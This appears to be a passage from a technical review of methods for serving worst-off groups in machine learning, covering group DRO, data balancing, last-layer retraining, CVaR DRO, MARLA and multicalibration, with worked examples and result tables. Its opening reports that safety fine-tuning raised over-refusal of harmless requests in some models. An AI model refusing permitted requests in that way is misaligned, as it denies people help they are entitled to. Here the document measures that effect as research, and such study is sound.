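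Both Apertus models improved on both safety measures, so reducing unsafe answers doesn't always increase over-refusal. But training on example answers alone raised Olmo's over-refusal from 2.7% to 28.4%, and DPO lowered it only to 19.8%. All four models also got worse at mathematics, by 7 to 16 points.

Protection also improved nearly as much in languages that were not in the training data as in those that were. This matters for the smallest languages, which may never have safety data of their own.

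The results on outside tests were less consistent. Llama's over-refusal hardly changed on MSafeTemp's own harmless requests, but rose by 20 points on OR-Bench. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of OR-Bench's requests are actually harmful, so some of these extra refusals may be correct. On PolyTox, a test of toxic output, two of the four models did slightly worse than before. Some of the gains may therefore depend on the test requests and training data coming from the same process.

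Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that went through both calibration and template training, but the two results are not directly comparable. After template training, it gave unsafe answers to 2.0% of harmful requests, averaged over up to 60 languages of all kinds. After calibration, it failed to refuse 52% of harmful requests in six low-resource languages, and only this study counted garbled or harmless replies as failures. A fair comparison would apply both repairs to the same model and report unsafe answers, useless answers and over-refusal separately for each language.

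## Training for the worst-served group

Calibration and template training repair only refusal, in languages a developer has chosen. A more general approach, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), changes the training objective to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. This applies the maximin standard to training.

Most later work builds on the version by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They tested it on image classifiers and on BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. Their accuracy figures are out of date, but the method is still in use.

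### The objective and the algorithm

Let *L*ᵍ(θ) be the mean loss on group *g*'s training examples for a model with parameters θ. Group DRO looks for

min over θ of [ max over *g* of *L*ᵍ(θ) ].

Each training example needs a group label, but the finished model doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to. The same objective can be written with weights:

min over θ of [ max over *q* of Σ *q*ᵍ*L*ᵍ(θ) ],

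where the *q*ᵍ are imaginary group shares that add up to 1. The two versions are equal because, as explained earlier, the worst possible mix of groups consists entirely of the worst-served one.

The second version describes a game in the mathematical sense. One player picks the model's parameters to make the weighted loss small, and the other picks the weights to make it large. The training program plays both sides in turn, repeating these steps:

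1. Pick a group at random, giving every group the same chance whatever its size.
2. Pick a random training example from that group and compute the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply the group's weight by *e*^(η × loss), where η is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on this example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

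In practice the program uses a batch of examples at each step, so it can update several weights together. Here is one such update with η = 1:

| | Old weight | Loss | Multiplier | Weight × multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.2 | *e*^0.2 = 1.221 | 0.611 | 0.354 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.8 | *e*^0.8 = 2.226 | 1.113 | 0.646 |

An example from group B now changes the model almost twice as much as one from group A. If the losses stayed the same, the next update would move the weights to 0.231 for A and 0.769 for B. If B's loss fell below A's, A's weight would start to rise again. With η = 0.1, the first update would have moved the weights only to 0.485 for A and 0.515 for B.

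An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Their version shifts the weight gradually and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They proved that its error after *T* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. But the proof requires the loss to be convex (roughly bowl-shaped), and a neural network's loss isn't.

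#### Why not fix the weights in advance?

A developer could simply give small groups more weight from the start. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always has the group DRO solution among its best models, though finding those weights is as hard as running group DRO. For other losses, there may be no such weights. Suppose only three models are possible:

| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Worst loss |
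|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Model 3 has the lowest worst-group loss, but its weighted average loss is 0.6 for any weights. At least one of models 1 and 2 always has a weighted average of 0.5 or less, so minimizing the average with fixed weights would never select model 3. This simplifies a counterexample from Sagawa and colleagues.

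### What the guarantee covers

If group B has the highest loss, 0.5, and each group's loss is the same on new examples as on the training examples, the average loss can't exceed 0.5 for any mixture of the groups.

Like the earlier rule about worst-group accuracy, this guarantee doesn't cover changes within a group. Suppose 20% of B's messages are in a dialect and have an average loss of 1.1, while the rest average 0.35. B's average loss is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.5. If the dialect share rises to 60%, B's average loss becomes 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.8, well above the limit.

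If the developer treated the dialect messages as a third group, the guarantee would also cover changes in their share. Training would also target their loss of 1.1, which B's average had hidden. But the developer would need to know about the dialect beforehand and have enough labelled examples of it.

### Why group DRO can fail in large networks

The guarantee also depends on losses being about the same on new examples as on training examples. Large networks often fail to meet this condition, as Sagawa and colleagues showed with MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

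In the training data, 76% of the pairs whose second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" are contradictions. A model can therefore do well on average by treating these words as a sign of contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues split the pairs into six groups, according to which of the three answers is correct and whether the second sentence contains one of these words. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains one of these words but follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

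They also used two sets of photographs. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and blond men are rare. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and most birds appear against their usual background. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new examples.

| Dataset and training | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, trained to the end | 65.7% | 66.4% |
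| MultiNLI, stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| CelebA, trained to the end | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Waterbirds, trained to the end | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |

After training to the end on MultiNLI, both models got at least 99% of the training examples right in every group, so reweighting the groups by their losses could change very little. If two groups' losses are 0.001 and 0.004, one update with η = 1 moves their weights only from 0.5 each to 0.499 and 0.501. Yet both models got about a third of the worst group's new examples wrong, because they had fitted the rare training examples without learning a rule that worked on others.

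Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues regularised their models with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. A regularised model can't fit every example, so the training objective determines which groups it fits badly. Average-loss training then loses accuracy on the small groups, while group DRO preserves it. On MultiNLI, with early stopping for both methods, group DRO's accuracy was 11.7 points higher on the worst group and 1.4 points lower on average.

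The image results make group DRO look better than it is, because regularisation made average-loss training much worse. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy. Average-loss training then reached 79.7% on CelebA, against 86.9% for group DRO, and 85.5% on Waterbirds, against 87.1%. Group DRO kept its large advantage on MultiNLI, with 78.0% against 67.6%.

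#### Allowing for small groups

Accuracy usually drops more for small groups when a model moves from training examples to new ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n*ᵍ to each group's loss, where *n*ᵍ is the group's size and *C* is a constant that the developer chooses. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group in Waterbirds, which has 56 photographs, and 0.03 for the largest, which has 3,498. The addition shifts weight towards small groups without changing what the model learns from any one example.

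This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With *C* = 4, the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

#### When the loss can't reach zero

A model can't get its pretraining loss close to zero, because the next word in a text is partly unpredictable. The failure above is therefore mainly a risk when a developer fine-tunes a model with many passes over a small dataset.

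But a loss that can't reach zero causes a different problem. Suppose 0.8 were the lowest possible loss for group B in the worked update. After ten updates with unchanged losses, B would have 99.8% of the weight, and training would almost ignore A without helping B. The regret standard tries to avoid this weakness of maximin.

### Toxic comments and product reviews

CivilComments, the toxicity dataset from WILDS, is a common test of group DRO on text. Koh and colleagues report that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. This was still more than 20 points below the average accuracy of a model trained to minimize average loss.

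With eight identities and two possible answers, the dataset has 16 overlapping groups. Idrissi and colleagues found that 16.4% of training comments that mention any of the identities are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

These labels describe the comments, but researchers sometimes mistake them for facts about the writers. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023), for example, describes them as the gender, race and religion of each comment's author.

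Group DRO didn't help when the groups were people. On the Amazon reviews, accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile was 53.3% with group DRO and 53.8% with average-loss training. The test used reviewers who weren't in the training data, so group DRO's guarantee, which covers only mixtures of the named groups, didn't apply. Group DRO also scored below average-loss training on the other eight WILDS datasets, most of which involve new places or sources, such as hospitals that supplied no training data.

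### Which shifts the methods help with

Yang and colleagues made a much broader comparison, training over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They distinguished four kinds of shift. They also tested rebalancing the data only when training a network's final layer, which picks the answer, or only when training the layers before it. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in points, with examples from a toxicity filter.

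| Kind of shift | Example of the problem in the training data | Final layer rebalanced | Earlier layers rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Comments that mention Muslims are unusually often toxic | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | Few comments are toxic | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | Few comments are in a certain dialect | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation | No comments are in that dialect | −0.4 | −0.4 |

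The full set of algorithms showed the same pattern: they consistently outperformed average-loss training on spurious correlations and class imbalance, made little difference for attribute imbalance, and did worse when a group was missing from the training data. This is discouraging for people whose language is rare or absent in the data.

However, these main results come from tests in which the algorithms had no group labels, so Group DRO treated each answer, such as "toxic" or "harmless", as a group. On MultiNLI, which Yang and colleagues class as attribute imbalance, it scored 64.1% for the worst group, below the 66.4% for average-loss training. It had scored 77.7% when Sagawa and colleagues used group labels. So good labels can help with attribute imbalance too, though they can't help with a group that has no examples.

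Without group labels, group DRO raised average worst-group accuracy across the 12 datasets from 59.9% to 64.5%, but more than half of that gain came from a single collection of chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.7%.

#### The trade-off with precision

Yang and colleagues warned that a model can gain worst-group accuracy but lose precision. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 comments mention a certain religion and 100 of them are toxic.

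| | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Worst-group accuracy | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 60% | 57% |
| Filter 2 | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 80% | 31% |

Filter 2 has much higher worst-group accuracy because it misses fewer toxic comments. But it also flags four times as many harmless comments about the religion, and more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Whether Filter 2 is an improvement depends on what happens to flagged comments, since sending them to a human moderator does less harm than deleting them.

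### Balancing the data

A much simpler way to help a small group is to balance the data before or during training. The developer can discard examples from the larger groups or draw examples from the smaller ones more often. The developer can also balance the data by class, meaning the correct answer, and this needs no group labels. Idrissi and colleagues compared these options with group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the two text datasets and its average over all four datasets, including CelebA and Waterbirds.

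| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Classes balanced by discarding | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Classes balanced by drawing more often | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Groups balanced by discarding | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Groups balanced by drawing more often | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

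Discarding examples until the groups were equal in size took about a seventh as long as group DRO and scored only 1.7 points lower on average. That difference comes entirely from MultiNLI, since discarding scored slightly higher on the other three datasets together.

Group DRO's algorithm balances the groups by sampling each equally often, but it also adjusts their weights in response to the loss. This adjustment may matter on MultiNLI because a small group isn't always a hard one. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups there without adapting the weights, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, lower than with average-loss training, apparently because this favored the rare group at the expense of others. Discarding examples to balance the groups would also leave only about 4% of the MultiNLI data, in six groups of 1,521 examples each.

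Both approaches need some group labels. Even if training uses none, developers usually choose the settings and when to stop training on a separate validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues made that choice by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO's average score fell by 14.9 points. Labeling groups in a small validation set may therefore be a better use of money than labeling them in all the training data.

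#### When balancing makes things worse

Balancing by class can fail badly. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained models for longer than usual and tracked worst-group accuracy throughout. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed when they sampled examples of the rarer class more often or gave those examples more weight in the loss, and it could end up no better than without balancing.

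They believe the cause is overfitting. CelebA has 5.7 times as many photographs of non-blond people as of blond people, so balancing shows the network each blond photograph 5.7 times as often as each non-blond one. Only 1,387 of the blond photographs show men. A network that sees the same few men repeatedly can memorise them instead of learning to recognise blond hair on other men. Stopping training at the right moment appeared to prevent the collapse, but choosing that moment requires a suitable validation set.

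Group DRO carries a similar risk. Because it samples groups equally often, an example from the smallest MultiNLI group comes up about 44 times as often as one from the largest. This is another reason its results depend so much on regularisation.

Discarding data avoids the repetition but can remove examples the model needs from a small group. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 toxic comments and 9,000 harmless ones, and 200 of the harmless ones are in a dialect. Randomly discarding harmless comments until 1,000 remain leaves only about 22 in the dialect, so the model has little chance to learn what harmless comments in that dialect look like. LaBonte and colleagues found this effect on Waterbirds, where balancing the classes cut the number of photographs of land birds on water from 184 to about 56 and lowered worst-group accuracy.

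Their remedy combines the two methods. They discard some of the larger class, for example until it is three times the size of the smaller one, then draw the smaller class more often to make up the difference. The combination beat either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but on CelebA discarding alone did best. The combination reached 77.6% on CivilComments, but that figure is for four broad groups and isn't comparable with the 70.0% for 16 groups.

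They also found that larger models generally did better on the worst-served group, but only with a suitable form of balancing. Without it, a larger model could do no better than a smaller one, or even worse. Their largest model had about 100 million parameters, so the finding may not hold for current language models.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier's earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer weights each feature to choose an answer. A model might learn the right features but weight them badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found evidence of this on the Waterbirds dataset in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. This accuracy rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with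 plain grey, so the network had learned to recognise the birds.

In this method, the developer trains a model in the ordinary way, then replaces its last layer with one trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. Training the new layer takes minutes on one GPU. The table shows the results on text, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Where it used group labels | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
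|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | Nowhere | 65.9% (82.8%) | 55.6% (92.1%) |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 74.7% (82.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

Last-layer retraining matched group DRO on CivilComments and came within 3 points of it on MultiNLI, using far fewer group labels. But the overall error rate on CivilComments rose from about 8% to 13%.

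The method can only reweight features the model already has. If a toxicity filter has never learned what a dialect's words mean, a new last layer can't supply the meaning. Yang and colleagues similarly found that rebalancing the final layer didn't help with attribute imbalance, but improving the earlier layers did. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to misleading features.

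*Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) tested several explanations on the same four datasets and concluded that the benefit comes mainly from better group balance in the data used for retraining. If so, a developer would gain more from collecting a few good examples from each group than from finding a better way to retrain the layer.

### Group DRO for reasoning

Researchers have recently applied group DRO to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,100 mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by difficulty, based on how often the model had recently solved each one, so problems changed groups as the model improved.

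They tried two methods separately. One gives each difficulty level a weight of *e*^(η × loss), where the loss is a smoothed average of recent losses, and multiplies the effect of each attempt by its level's weight. It uses the average loss per problem instead of the total so that common levels don't dominate.

The other method varies how many attempts the model makes per problem at each level, while keeping the overall average at four. More attempts make the training signal less noisy, and the best number is proportional to the square root of the noise variance at that level. If two equally common levels have variances of 1 and 9, the model should make 2 attempts per problem at the first level and 6 at the second. Compared with making 4 at both, this lowers the average noise variance of the training signal from 1.25 to 1.

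The table shows the share of test problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Difficulty levels weighted | Attempts reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are 5 to 7 points, which Panaganti and colleagues report as relative gains of 9% to 13%. They used the best checkpoint from each run, which may inflate the scores somewhat. In a smaller test of the weighting method on the MATH problem collection, worst-group accuracy on a single attempt rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

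These results are good evidence that adaptive weights can improve a modern language model's reasoning, but not that they make its service more equal, because a difficulty level isn't a group of people. Suppose the hardest level has 950 competition problems in English and 50 everyday problems in Swahili, and the model solves 10% of each. If it learns to solve 31% of the English problems but still solves only 10% of the Swahili ones, accuracy at that level rises to about 30%.

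The weighting doesn't always favour the hardest problems either. This kind of reinforcement learning compares each attempt at a problem with the average of the other attempts. If every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from, however large the weight. Panaganti and colleagues found that the weight moved towards problems at the edge of the model's ability instead of staying on those it could never solve. That is sensible for improving a model's mathematics, but it might not help a group whose questions the model always gets wrong.

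The same algorithm could use languages or dialects as its groups if the problems were labeled accordingly. To test whether this makes performance more equal, researchers would need to measure accuracy in each language or dialect before and after training, including those in which the model initially solves almost no problems.

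## Groups that are unlabelled, unknown or overlapping

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but developers rarely know which groups their users belong to. Most online services don't ask about race or schooling, and the law sometimes forbids asking. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask an applicant's race, with exceptions such as mortgages. Developers also have to guess which traits will matter. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when new variants, vaccines and treatments kept changing which groups of patients doctors needed to distinguish.

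Listing every group is impractical too. Ten yes-or-no traits give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If a group can be defined by any number of these traits, as "women over 65" is by sex and age, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, and each person belongs to 1,024 of them. Many of these groups would be too small to measure.

Training only for the groups a developer can name may harm other groups. In a simulation by Gourabathina and colleagues, a cue that helped with two named groups was misleading for a hidden group one-fifth the size of each. Accuracy on the hidden group was 82% with average-loss training and 42% with group DRO. The test was harsh because group DRO gave the hidden group's examples no weight. In practice, a developer could put all unlabelled examples in a separate group.

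### Protecting any large enough share

A developer can limit the average loss of every group that makes up at least 10% of the data, without knowing who is in it, by reducing the average loss on the 10% of examples with the highest losses. This works because no group of that size can have a higher average loss than those examples. The method is called CVaR DRO, after "conditional value at risk", a measure from finance.

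*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* uses a smoother version. If α is the smallest share to protect, training minimises

*C* × √(mean of [loss − η]₊²) + η, with *C* = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1).

The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, so examples with a loss below the threshold η add nothing to the mean. If η is 0.5, a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.04 to the mean and a loss of 1.5 contributes 1, or 25 times as much. The whole expression is never lower than the average loss of any group with a share of at least α. The developer tries several values of η and keeps the one that makes the expression smallest.

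In the simulated service that lost almost all of one group, this method kept accuracy at about 80%. The researchers also built autocomplete systems from tweets and asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using them. Some workers got tweets classified as African American English. In a simulation based on the workers' answers, the method raised that group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction fell slightly for standard English. The workers didn't have to speak the dialect they were typing, and the systems predicted each word only from the one before, so this is weak evidence about current chatbots.

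The method assumes that high losses come from neglected people, but they can also come from wrong labels. Suppose 5% of comments are in a dialect, and a toxicity filter gives their correct labels a probability of 40%, a loss of about 0.9. Another 5% are mislabelled, and the filter gives those wrong labels a probability of only 2%, a loss of about 3.9. The 5% of examples with the highest loss are then all mislabelled, and training will push the filter to reproduce the labelling mistakes instead of learning the dialect. A better filter would give the wrong labels an even lower probability, which would raise their loss further. *Fairness Without Demographics* acknowledges that an attacker could also create high-loss examples that resemble a minority, and advises against using the method for decisions such as loans or admissions.

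### Using a first model's mistakes

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a model briefly in the ordinary way and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on all the data, with those examples repeated many times. They assume that a briefly trained model learns the easy patterns of the majority first, so its mistakes will include many examples from neglected groups.

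This raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments, almost matching group DRO's 69.9%, and from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI, well below group DRO's 77.7%. CVaR DRO reached only 60.5% and 68.0%, respectively. It picks new examples to focus on throughout training, and Liu and colleagues found that updating their own list of mistakes too often also lowered accuracy.

The mistakes are a rough guide to the worst-served group. On CivilComments, they included 97% of that group's training examples. These examples made up only 8% of all the mistakes, but that was still far more than the group's 0.9% share of the data. On MultiNLI, the worst-served group made up 1.0% of the data and only 2.2% of the mistakes, which may be why the method helped less there.

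### The labels used to choose settings

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but someone has to decide when to stop training the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong when training the second. Liu and colleagues made these choices using a validation set with group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy when they chose settings by average accuracy instead. Learning from Failure also uses one model's mistakes to train a second.

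| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without the labels, these methods lose between 14 and 53 points. The phrase "without group labels" in a paper that reports good results may therefore mean only that the training examples had no group labels.

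The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled photographs worked as well as the full set of about 1,200, though accuracy fell to 76.0% with about 60. But the developer still has to know which groups to label.

### Correcting the directions where errors concentrate

Gourabathina and colleagues designed their method, MARLA, for developers who don't know the relevant groups. It starts from a model trained in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data, and uses the other 20% to correct the model's last layer:

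1. For each held-out example, find the probability *p* that the model gives to the correct answer.
2. Give the example a weight proportional to *e*^(γ(1 − *p*)), so that examples the model handles badly count for more. The developer chooses γ.
3. Take the list of features that the model computes for each example, and find the *k* directions in which these lists vary most, counting each example by its weight.
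4. Train a correction to the model's answers that can use only those *k* directions.

With *z* as the list of features and *V* as the *k* directions, the corrected scores for the possible answers are

original scores + *A*ᵀ*V*ᵀ*z*,

and training changes only the numbers in *A*. For BERT on CivilComments, the last layer has 768 × 2 = 1,536 weights, but a correction with *k* = 4 has only 8 numbers to learn. This leaves less room to memorise a few odd examples. The choice of directions matters as well. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 71.6% with MARLA's directions, 60.1% with random ones and 54.2% with the directions of greatest variation when every example had equal weight.

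#### Tests with different amounts of group knowledge

Gourabathina and colleagues compared MARLA with 24 other methods on seven datasets of images, text and medical records, though not every method has a result for every dataset. In the first set of tests, no method was supposed to use group labels, even to choose settings. The researchers chose settings by accuracy on the answer the model got right least often, such as "toxic" or "harmless". The table shows worst-group accuracy on the five image and text datasets, including CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

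| Dataset | Average-loss training | Best other method without group labels | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 91.0% | 90.1% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 75.8% | 75.3% |

MARLA clearly beats average-loss training, but it leads the best alternative by at most 1.7 points here. Just Train Twice scored 51.0% on CivilComments under these conditions, 18 points below its original result.

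In the tests with partial knowledge, only one trait was revealed, but accuracy was measured across all groups. With settings chosen using only labels for mentions of Muslims, MARLA scored 65.2% for the worst-served of all the CivilComments groups, compared with 64.1% for last-layer retraining and 63.3% for group DRO. Over three runs, differences this small could be due to chance. MARLA had the highest score in six of nine such tests.

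With full knowledge of the groups, MARLA reached 72.9% on CivilComments but only 69.6% on MultiNLI, 8 points below group DRO's published result. A developer who knows all the relevant groups may therefore do better with a method that uses them.

MARLA adds little time to ordinary training. On CivilComments, ordinary training followed by the correction took 165 minutes, compared with 146 for ordinary training alone and 442 for Just Train Twice.

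#### Where the evidence is weaker

Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is rare. In GRACE, a registry of heart patients, only 3.6% of patients died in hospital, so a model that predicts everyone will live is right about 96% of the time. The ordinary model was 92.5% accurate for the worst-served group by age and sex, but identified only 2.3% of the deaths. MARLA identified 78.1% of the deaths, though its worst-group accuracy was lower, at 81.6%.

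However, MARLA's published figures for GRACE are inconsistent. The paper reports that the method identified 78.1% of deaths and 91.3% of survivors. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two figures, which would be 84.7%, but the paper gives 77.1%. At least one figure must be wrong, so it isn't clear how many false alarms the method causes.

Gourabathina and colleagues also warn that MARLA can go wrong when labels are noisy. The risk looks greatest for text, where they used values of γ from 200 to 5,000. With γ = 500, an example whose recorded answer the model gives a probability of 1% has *e*⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of one given 2%. Nearly all the weight then goes to the examples the model got most confidently wrong, and many of these are likely to be mislabelled.

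Like last-layer retraining, the correction can't add features that the model never learned. The language models in these tests were versions of BERT. With the larger version, the gain on MultiNLI was 1.3 points, less than the variation between runs.

### Reliable probabilities for overlapping groups

A different aim is to tell every user accurately how much to trust an answer. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers scored at 80% are correct. A score can be calibrated overall but not for each group. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3's confidence was calibrated only in English.

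Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a chosen family, including groups that overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure the error for group *g* as

*K*ᵍ = Σ (share of the group's answers with score *v*) × (*v* − share of those answers that are correct)²,

summed over all scores *v*. The requirement is *K*ᵍ ≤ α/μᵍ for every group, where μᵍ is the group's share of the data and α is now a tolerance chosen by the developer. This allows larger errors for smaller groups. With α = 0.001, the typical error can be at most 4.5 points for a group with half of the data, but 32 points for a group with 1% of it. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) similarly warns that one common measure can be small for a small group even when its scores are badly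 wrong.

The family has to include combinations of traits. Suppose four equally large sets of users all get answers with a score of 80%, and the shares of correct answers are:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 60% | 100% |
| Standard English | 100% | 60% |

Every row and column averages 80%, so the score is calibrated for dialect speakers, standard English speakers, younger people and older people. But it is 20 points too high for dialect speakers under 65.

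To fix this, a program looks for the combination of group and score with the largest error, counting both the number of answers affected and the squared size of the error. It replaces that score with the actual share of correct answers, here changing 80% to 60% for younger dialect speakers, then searches again. Correcting the scores for one group can make them less accurate for an overlapping group, so the program keeps checking all the groups. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) notes that the problem is trivial without overlap, because the developer can calibrate each group separately. Each correction also reduces the score's overall mean squared error, so improving the scores for one group does not require making them worse for another. However, *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the predictor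 becomes more complex.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied the idea to language models, with groups based on the prompt. Its example is a score that is right on average but too high for academic citations and too low for the capitals of US states. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. They tested Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions. On MMLU, the mean squared error of the scores was 0.233 before calibration, 0.137 after ordinary calibration, 0.127 after calibration by topic and 0.112 after calibration by both topic and reasoning. Across the four sets, adding the reasoning groups reduced the error by 4.5% to 15% compared with topics alone.

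They also found real errors that cancelled out. For computer security questions with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76%, close to the 75% of answers that were correct. But only 50% were correct when the model had considered several plausible answers, compared with 91% otherwise.

None of these groups were groups of people. Using the method for people would require a program that recognises their groups from the input, and representative answers marked right or wrong. Multicalibration also doesn't make service equal. If a model is right 95% of the time for group A and 75% for group B, it can satisfy the requirement by reporting those figures as its confidence. Users in group B would know to be careful, but they would still get more wrong answers.

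### Guessing groups from names or language

Researchers often fill in missing group labels by guessing people's gender or race from their names. These guesses are least accurate for some of the people fairness research most needs to count. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, cite a survey of 19,924 scholars in which the best tool misgendered 43% of Chinese women, and every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary people.

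Wrong group labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose accuracy is 95% for group A and 75% for group B, but 10% of the people labelled A are really in B, and 30% of those labelled B are really in A. If the model is as accurate for mislabelled people as for others in their true group, the measured accuracies are 93% and 81%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

Pipal and colleagues measured this effect on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. Black voters were 53 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats, but labels from every tool understated this gap by 36% to 65%. The statistical method BIRDiE came within about one percentage point of the true gap. It uses each person's probability of belonging to each race instead of a single label, and estimates race and the outcome together. It assumes that names are unrelated to the outcome among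 people of the same race and location. This assumption could fail for a chatbot if, for example, names within a group are related to how fluently people write English.

Mislabelled people may also differ from the rest of their group. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) cites evidence that members of racial minorities are most likely to be misclassified as white if they live in wealthy, educated and politically active neighbourhoods. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that errors in guessed race varied with the racial make-up and economic conditions of ZIP codes. Correcting only for the average error rate would miss these patterns.

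Language models are not an easy way to fill in missing group labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of a set of voters by race, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. On the same voters, an older tool called pyethnicity was correct 90.0% of the time. The voters Haiku left unlabelled were disproportionately older Black voters, and its labels overstated the 4.3-year age gap between White and Black voters by 6 years.

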